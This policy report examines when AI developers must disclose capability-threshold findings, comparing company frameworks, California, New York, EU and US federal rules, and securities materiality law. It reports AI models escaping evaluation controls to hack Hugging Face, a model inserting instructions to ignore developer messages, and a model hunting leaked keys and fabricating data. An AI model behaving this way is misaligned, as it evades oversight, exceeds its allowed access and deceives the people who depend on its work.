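# When must an AI developer disclose that a capability threshold has been crossed?

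## Capability thresholds and the companies that test for them

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer says, in advance, that a model will need stronger safeguards. Developers are most concerned about models that can help with chemical and biological weapons, attack computer systems, or automate AI research. Leading developers publish their thresholds in policies called safety frameworks, which also describe what the company will do when a model crosses one. They test new models against these thresholds during development and before release. Companies use some models only for their own coding or research, a practice known as internal deployment. If a test shows that an unreleased model can do something dangerous, only the developer knows at first. A disclosure duty would specify whom the developer must tell and how soon.

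OpenAI staff spent a few days testing Astra, a model still in development, and on the night of 6 August 2026 they concluded that they could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability. OpenAI published the conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Critical is the higher of the two levels in OpenAI's framework, above High. A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

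OpenAI also told the US government that it planned to delay the release, apparently without any rule requiring it to. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed Astra had the ability, having earlier concluded only that it could not rule it out. It released the model two days later, four weeks after that earlier conclusion, with stronger protections against misuse, which it described in a *Safety overview* (2026).

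### How a developer reaches a finding

A threshold finding is a developer's conclusion, based on tests, that a model has crossed a capability threshold or that the developer cannot rule this out. The second case counts because a model that fails a test may still have the capability if the testers gave it poor prompts, too few attempts or the wrong tools.

Anthropic described the procedure in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it used from May 2025 to February 2026. Staff first had to identify who might misuse the model, how they might do it, and which missing skill currently holds them back, and then test the model for that skill. Because someone who stole the model or a clever user might get around its refusals, staff tested versions without the safety training that teaches it to refuse. They also used the prompting and fine-tuning that a realistic attacker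 could carry out, and forecast informally whether further training would change the results before the next round of tests. Ideally, the whole process would take about a month.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, then received a written report and decided whether the model was far enough below the threshold. The company promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" if it could not show this. Anthropic expected that it might have to do so long before a model was demonstrably close to the threshold.

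Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is largely a matter of judgement, and increasingly so. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". The model scored so well on the existing tests that the company could no longer learn much from them, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, did not think that Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

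Weapons tests have a similar weakness. Anthropic decided that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could not replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to design a novel chemical or biological weapon. According to an outside review by MCNAIR, most of the case for that decision depended on red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help from a model and judge its answers. The model fell short on strategic judgement and expert-level ideas, which are hard to score.

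A finding that a threshold has been crossed is therefore more a judgment than a measurement. If the duty to disclose begins only when the developer makes that finding, the developer has some control over whether it has anything to disclose.

### Findings and incidents

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the first Astra announcement, OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing its work. One was the finding about Astra. The other was an incident in which different OpenAI models escaped their intended controls while being evaluated and reached the internet. They exploited vulnerabilities, broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models and data), and accessed a limited amount of private data.

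Incidents and threshold findings call for different rules. An incident has already happened, usually to somebody. Hugging Face had its own logs and engineers, and could have disclosed the incident whatever OpenAI preferred. With Astra, nothing had yet gone wrong, no outsider had a complaint, and the evidence was inside the company. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a public monitor of AI events. It labels an entry an incident if harm has occurred and a hazard if harm could plausibly follow, so a threshold finding is at most a hazard.

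A deadline is also easier to write for incidents, as OpenAI did in September 2026. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the new procedure. Any employee may flag a suspected case of model misbehaviour for review by the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI says it will publicly report a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, mostly those that involve other companies, take longer and have no fixed limit. An employee who thinks the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leadership if the reviewers disagree.

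OpenAI released six cases with the procedure that illustrate its scope. In one, an unreleased model of the Astra family wrote directions to ignore developer messages into its own working summaries, 27 of them. In another, a model searched a public code site for leaked access keys and then fabricated earnings data when it could not get the real figures. The earliest case occurred the previous October, about eleven months before it became public. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company acted voluntarily because there was "no industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards". The new deadlines apply to what models have done, not to test results that show what a model could do.

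### What the developers promise to disclose

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4), relies mainly on periodic publication to disclose findings about capability thresholds. The company "will publish" a Risk Report every three to six months, and in it "will also discuss" whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. Each report describes the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model could pose risks well beyond those it has already analysed in public.

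For internal models, that second promise covers only two kinds of risk: automated research, and misalignment in high-stakes settings, meaning AI systems that might sabotage the work people entrust to them. A finding about biological weapons in a model that Anthropic used only internally would not start the 30-day period. Neither would a finding like the one about Astra, because none of Anthropic's four current thresholds covers cyberattacks.

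The wording is also looser when the news is likely to be bad. Anthropic "may redact" information for reasons that include trade secrets and public safety, though it "will aim to minimize" redactions and commits to disclosing that each one exists. If an employee's report of a policy breach proves correct and involves a material safety risk, the company "will promptly notify the Board" but "may provide public notice".

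In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than the baseline protections of the time. Version 3.4 has no equivalent promise. The closest commitment is a plan to identify the most worrying routes to novel weapons and share policy recommendations about them with policymakers. This is useful, but it does not commit Anthropic to telling a government that a particular model has crossed a threshold.

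Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 is an example of periodic disclosure. It was published on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the report described an unreleased "Model 2", which staff used "heavily" and which brought a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. The OECD monitor's machine-written summary, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), attributed the decision to keep the model private to growing worries about risk, but Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never meant to release.

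The same Risk Report also disclosed a lapse that had lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, which The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Readers learned of the lapse about four months after it ended, but they learned of it from the company itself, in a document it had committed to publish. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, similarly says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Risk Reports add transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting.

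OpenAI's main promise, made when it revised its framework in April 2025, is to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". But the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model at the Critical level to have safeguards during development too, when a release may be months away or may never come. The promise to publish therefore takes effect later than the danger the framework addresses. OpenAI did more than it had promised when it announced the Astra finding within a day, and it has since said that it will revise the framework. It also keeps a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal obligations, as Anthropic does with its own compliance documents, and the two OpenAI frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

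Google DeepMind comes closest to promising to inform governments, though its wording is weaker and its conditions are stricter. In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that it would "aim to" share information with the appropriate authorities if a model reached one of its thresholds and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. It "may" also consider telling other outside organisations. The aim does not apply if the company judges that its safeguards have dealt with the risk, and an outsider would have no way to check that judgement.

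None of the three firmly promises to tell a government promptly that an unreleased model has crossed a threshold. This fits a wider pattern. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists timelines for when developers must run their tests among the elements such policies share, but it doesn't list a deadline for telling anyone the result.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant steps such as pausing development, and often left it unclear who had the final decision. The low scores partly reflect strict criteria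 and a young field. But a company that adopted the best practices already in use among the twelve would have scored 54%, so the state of the science does not fully explain the vagueness. The scores cover whole frameworks, not just their disclosure clauses, and Anthropic's score predates the February 2026 rewrite of its framework.

### Securities disclosure and the listed developers

Investors have long had a similar problem, since a company's managers know things about it that shareholders do not. Under US securities law, a company selling shares to the public for the first time must give buyers a prospectus describing its business, finances and main risks. It must then file an annual report and a report for each of the other three quarters. Certain events also require a current report on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. These include bankruptcy, the departure of a chief executive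 and, since 2023, a material cybersecurity incident. An incident is material if it is substantially likely to matter to a reasonable investor.

Besides requiring filings, securities law imposes a general ban on misleading statements, including outright falsehoods and half-truths, which are literally true but mislead because of what they leave out. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, enforces these rules, and investors who lose money can sue.

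The safety frameworks already resemble parts of the securities disclosure system. Anthropic's Risk Reports work like periodic reports, and its 30-day analyses work like slow current reports. OpenAI's announcement of 7 August also worked like a current report, though no securities rule required it. However, the developers set their own reporting schedules and can change them. Anthropic has published five versions of its policy in 2026 alone.

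Securities law now applies directly to several developers. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab have long belonged to listed companies, Alphabet and Meta Platforms. SpaceX, which includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has been listed since June 2026, and Anthropic since 19 November 2026. All four companies must file periodic and current reports, and investors may rely on their public statements about AI safety. OpenAI appears to still be private. If so, it doesn't have to file current reports, but the ban on misleading investors still applies when it sells its shares.

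## What AI laws and pledges require today

AI laws cover both private and publicly traded developers, and they address dangerous capabilities directly. But none of the main US and EU laws requires a developer to promptly report that a model has crossed a capability threshold if the model is unreleased and has harmed nobody. California's law comes closest, because it requires large developers to send the state a confidential summary of certain risks every three months. The other legal duties depend on harm, release, or the amount of computing power used in training. The US federal government has no general reporting rule for AI developers, and it learns of findings mainly when developers choose to share them.

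### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The online archive AGORA reproduces its text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

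A developer must file an incident report only after a critical safety incident. The definition of that term depends on "catastrophic risk", which means a significant risk, foreseeable to the developer, that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. In the incident, the model must also do at least one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

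A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

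Only the last of these can happen without harm, and it still requires the model to have done something. A threshold finding is about what a model could do, and it usually comes from the kind of deliberate testing that the definition excludes. OpenAI's conclusion about Astra was therefore not a critical safety incident. The behavior of the Astra-family model that put directions to ignore developer messages in its own summaries is closer to one, but it would qualify only if it involved deception and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

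A developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES gives the date, explains why the event qualifies, describes it in a "short and plain statement", and notes whether it involved internal use of a model.

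A large developer must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer tells the office in writing that it will follow "another reasonable schedule." The duty applies even if a model has caused no harm and has not been released, so a threshold finding can reach the state before anyone outside the company has used the model.

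However, a developer that makes a finding the day after sending one summary could wait almost three months to report it in the next. The duty also covers only risks from internal use. Suppose tests show that a model could help a terrorist build a biological weapon, but only the company's own staff can use the model. The developer might reasonably conclude that internal use creates little catastrophic risk, and the summary might barely mention the finding. The wording suits other dangers better, such as a model that sabotages its overseers or escapes while staff are using it for research.

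The public learns of test results only at release. A large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use. A limited release to selected customers would seem to count, but giving the model to outsiders mainly to evaluate it does not.

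Under this rule, OpenAI could have stayed silent about Astra for the four weeks between its finding and the release. If it had shelved the model, it would not have had to publish a transparency report at all.

SB 53 also turns some of a developer's own promises into legal duties. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it defines and assesses its capability thresholds, and it must comply with that framework. If a developer promised in its framework to tell a government about every threshold finding within a week, California could enforce the promise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made no such firm promise, and a company that did could later withdraw it, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

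Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

Some readers worried that this would encourage silence. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an early summary of the act, one argued that a company could protect itself by not discussing catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts. Another replied that the law also requires developers to publish their frameworks and risk assessments, so they cannot avoid the subject completely. That reply is convincing when a company is about to release a model, but weaker before then, because the company does not yet have to publish any assessment of the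 model.

Under SB 53, the incident reports and internal-use summaries that developers send to Cal OES are exempt from California's public records law, and only staff who need the internal-use summaries may see them. The state may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, Cal OES must also produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. The law doesn't require a similar report on the internal-use summaries, so the public is least likely to see them, even though they are the part of SB 53 most likely to capture a threshold finding.

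Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, and only the state Attorney General can sue for them. The penalty clause covers large frontier developers that fail to publish or send a required document, fail to report an incident, make a forbidden statement or break their own framework. It does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must report critical safety incidents. The law also protects some employees who report dangers or violations.

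### The first year of SB 53

The first public dispute concerned a capability threshold. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model and published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on its testing. Chief executive Sam Altman said the model was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. OpenAI had therefore disclosed the finding, but critics disputed whether it had then applied the right safeguards.

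The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's new AI safety law. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework called for extra protections at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these protections in place before release.

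OpenAI replied that the extra protections were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this autonomy in proxy tests, and that its experts agreed. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

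The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed. OpenAI's defence relied on an interpretation of a document it had written. Most frameworks are vague, which makes a developer's duty to follow its own framework hard to enforce.

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. California said that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This fits the law's definition, since the attack killed and injured nobody and any damage was presumably far below $1 billion. If a real break-in at another company does not have to be reported, neither does a test result showing that a model could carry one out.

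OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted the law to cover conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose confidential information. The extended law would still be about what models do, so it would not cover a finding like the one about Astra.

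In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and the company's wider safety practices. His complaint relies on older, more general law, alleging that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and that its conduct is a public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

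Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation, far less than SB 53's maximum, but he is also asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any related profits. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major lab had identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, writes that he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack. The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI misled anyone, but the suit gives developers a reason to be careful about their public statements, even where SB 53 does not require a report.

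The gap between the two figures is also relevant to the design of SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks, with companies disclosing what they know and government bodies checking it. The paper concludes that California still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. If the complaint is right, officials learned of dozens of incidents by investigating, and the reporting rule alone would not have revealed them.

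### New York's RAISE Act

Singer, Bateman and colleagues note that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it is not yet binding.

The bill the legislature first passed defined reportable incidents more broadly. It covered a model acting on its own, the theft of a model, and a critical failure of controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amendments replaced much of this with wording close to California's, including the term "critical safety incident". Both versions require an event, so finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold would not by itself trigger a report.

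New York will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. Reports will go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The Attorney General will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Violations include making false statements.

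### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The company must do this within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will, so the duty can begin before the model's release. The Act presumes that a model meets the condition if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure.

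Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before training ends and before any test could show that the model has crossed a capability threshold. But the notice mainly establishes that a model is large and advanced. The developer does not have to report in it whether the model can design a pathogen or break into a power grid. A developer that notified the Commission in March and discovered a dangerous cyber capability in August would not have to file a second two-week notice because of the discovery.

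Developers of models in this class have further duties concerning what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. They must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The Act generally does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. It is less clear how far these duties extend to a model that a company uses only internally.

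The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail on the EU AI Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Others must show compliance another way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The Code's main disclosure document is the Model Report, which sets out a model's capabilities, the risks its developer found and the reasons for considering them acceptable. Signatories give it to the AI Office before putting the model on the EU market. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full version up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report first. The regulator would therefore learn that a model had crossed a threshold, in much more detail than a Californian summary gives, but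 usually still because the model was being released. After release, a signatory must update the report if it has reason to believe its case for the model's safety no longer holds.

Signatories to the Code must also estimate in their safety frameworks when they will first have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. The AI Office sees these frameworks, so it could know roughly when to expect a threshold finding, but the Code does not set a deadline for confirming that a threshold has been crossed.

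The Code's deadlines for serious incidents depend on the harm:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out of the company's control;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

These deadlines apply to the first report, and the company must submit further reports as it learns more. The five-day category is considerably wider than anything in SB 53 because it does not require injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would arguably fall within it, but a test showing that a model could carry out such an attack would not.

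The AI Office keeps most of this information confidential. Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only when doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The EU's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For a company with tens of billions in revenue, the maximum European fine is hundreds of times California's maximum of $1 million per violation, though a Californian case could involve several violations.

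### US federal practice

The federal approach is almost the reverse of California's. The federal government pays close attention to what unreleased models can do but relies on cooperation to find out. Its main instrument is President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which AGORA reproduces in *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the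 developer and the government can choose together. According to R&D World (2026), the 30-day period was shortened from 90 days.

This is the only arrangement described here that focuses on a capability threshold before release and lets someone other than the developer decide whether a model has crossed it. It avoids a weakness of most safety frameworks, in which a company judges its own model. However, it covers only cyber capabilities, so it excludes findings about biological weapons or automated AI research. Participation is also voluntary. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models, and it contains no penalty for a company that doesn't take part.

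Outsiders could not easily check how the system worked. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than two dozen other organisations wrote to Trump urging him to publish the framework. They accepted that parts might need to stay secret for national security, but argued that the public should know its standards and structure. They also warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

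The government can act forcefully once it learns of a dangerous capability. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had not published the order and that people learned of it from Anthropic.

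According to press reports summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another US company had told senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards, so Anthropic's own disclosure does not seem to have prompted the order. The method gave users access to the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 on 26 June and ended the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

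Mayer Brown, a law firm, doubted that the order had a secure legal basis. The department had never before treated an AI model as a controlled technology, and its earlier guidance was that using software remotely is not an export. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Export controls restrict who may use a model and do not require developers to report findings, but they do affect developers' incentives to report voluntarily. A company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for 18 days may be less willing to tell the government about a dangerous capability, or it may cooperate early to avoid the same treatment.

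Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI had already shown officials what the model could do, although no rule required it to. A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described the request as the first of its kind before a release. Altman told staff that he did not favour this as a long-term arrangement, but that OpenAI would work with the government.

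A broader pledge followed on 29 September, when Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should also assess it. An independent board committee should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

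Under the Accord, a threshold finding should at least reach the company's board, even if the model is still in training. The text does not require the company to tell the government or the public. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. He also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

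The Accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the six companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force in December. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish, and the commitments remain voluntary.

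### Duties and pledges compared

The duties in the first six rows are binding, although New York's begins only in 2027. Those in the last three are voluntary.

| Instrument | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: incident report | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Cal OES; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
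| SB 53: internal-use summary | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Cal OES, confidentially | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53: transparency report | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | Before or at deployment | The public | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from determining that one has occurred | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
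| EU AI Act: notice | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Two weeks | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act: incident report | Serious incident | Without undue delay; two to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | Same as for the notice |
| EU Code: Model Report | Placing a model on the EU market | Before release, with up to 15 business days' grace for the full version | AI Office | None under the Code itself; fines for breaching the Act |
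| June 2026 executive order | Developer chooses to ask whether its model is covered | None; government access lasts up to 30 days before release to other partners | NSA and other federal agencies | None |
| White House Accord | Company's own monitoring and audits | None for reporting a finding | Independent board committee | None |

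## Which findings count as material

Most duties in AI law begin with an event that legislators specified, such as a death, a release or a very large training run. Securities law also lists events, but its bans on misleading statements and insider trading depend on whether a fact is material, meaning substantially likely to matter to a reasonable investor. No statute lists the facts that qualify. Judges have developed the test in cases about mines, mergers and cold remedies, and no court appears to have applied it to a capability threshold.

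Materiality determines which facts a company may not misstate, or leave out of a statement that would mislead without them. It also determines which facts bar insiders from trading until the public knows them. But a company does not have to publish every material fact as soon as it learns of it.

### The Texas Gulf Sulphur case

The case that most resembles an early test result is *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co.* (1968), a ruling about a copper and zinc mine by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In 1959 Texas Gulf Sulphur, a mining company, surveyed a large area of eastern Canada from the air. It found several thousand anomalies, places where the rock conducted electricity unusually, including one on a tract called Kidd 55 near Timmins, Ontario.

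On 12 November 1963 the company finished drilling a first hole, 655 feet deep. Its chief geologist examined the core, the cylinder of rock the drill brought up, and estimated that it contained 1.15% copper and 8.64% zinc over 599 feet. A chemical analysis in December gave similar figures. Four of the company's expert witnesses later said they had never seen or heard of a comparable first hole.

The company controlled only a quarter of the tract and wanted to buy the rest cheaply. Its president, Claude Stephens, told the exploration team to keep the results secret, even from other officers and directors. The team hid the hole and drilled another one away from the anomaly to produce a barren core. It then stopped drilling until the end of March.

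Meanwhile, several people who knew about the core bought shares in the company. They also bought calls, which give the holder the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Before the discovery, these insiders and the people they were said to have tipped off owned 1,135 shares and no calls. By the end of March they had 8,235 shares and 12,300 calls. In February the company granted stock options to 26 officers and employees, including five who knew at least something about the hole. Neither the board nor the committee that granted the options had heard the results.

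Drilling resumed on 31 March 1964, and four more holes soon struck copper. Rumours spread, and on 11 April two New York newspapers reported a rich find. The next day Charles Fogarty, the company's executive vice president, said in a press release that the reports were exaggerated. He said most of the areas drilled in eastern Canada had contained nothing of value, and that recent work near Timmins had led to "preliminary indications that more drilling would be required". According to the SEC's experts, the company had by then found at least 6.2 million tons of ore. The company's experts replied that nobody could have calculated a figure so early.

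The company's shares cost about $17 when drilling began and $30 just before the press release, then slipped to just over $29 by 15 April. On 16 April the company announced a discovery of at least 25 million tons. The shares closed above $36 that day and reached $58 a month later, almost double the price for anyone who had read the release and sold on 15 April.

The SEC sued, and the trial judge decided that a single drill core was too "remote" from a working mine to be material, which cleared most of the insiders. The Second Circuit disagreed. It wrote that the materiality of a possible event depends on balancing its probability against its "anticipated magnitude", in light of everything else the company does. In November 1963 a mine was far from certain, but the chance was more than marginal and the mine would have been huge. The judges also treated the insiders' purchases as evidence that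 the core was material, because some of the buyers had never owned the company's shares or call options before and the core was the obvious reason to start.

The court accepted that buying land was a legitimate reason for secrecy, but said that people who knew the secret could not trade the company's shares. This applied even to Francis Coates, a director who heard the official announcement on 16 April and then called his son-in-law, a broker, shortly before 10:20 a.m. to order 2,000 shares. The news did not reach the Dow Jones ticker until 10:54.

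The judges disagreed about the press release. The majority thought the company should have disclosed the basic drilling results, but sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the release would have misled a reasonable investor. Judges Friendly and Hays thought it plainly would have.

Judge Moore, joined by the chief judge, dissented. He noted that the company had already drilled 65 equally promising anomalies and that most had been worthless. One mining engineer testified that he had once drilled a very attractive first hole, then 52 more around it, and found no more ore. Moore thought that announcing a probable mine in November 1963 would have been "the height of recklessness". That record is a good reason to doubt an anomaly before anyone drills it, but a weaker reason to doubt this core, which was much richer than the experts were used to.

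### How later cases changed the test

The Second Circuit defined material facts to include anything that "might affect the value" of a company's shares. In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a takeover case, the U.S. Supreme Court considered "might" too weak and required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important. The fact need not change the shareholder's decision, but it must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available.

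TSC had asked its shareholders to approve a sale to National Industries, which already owned 34% of the company. The documents it sent them disclosed that stake and the fact that National had nominated half of TSC's directors, but not that National's president chaired TSC's board. Given those disclosures, the justices could not say that the missing detail was obviously important. For the same reason, confirming that a model has crossed a capability threshold changes the total mix less if the AI developer has already told investors that this would probably happen than if it has spent a year reassuring them.

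The justices also worried that if the standard were too low, managers afraid of lawsuits might bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". Developers run many tests on each model, so a rule that treated every worrying score as material could have the same effect.

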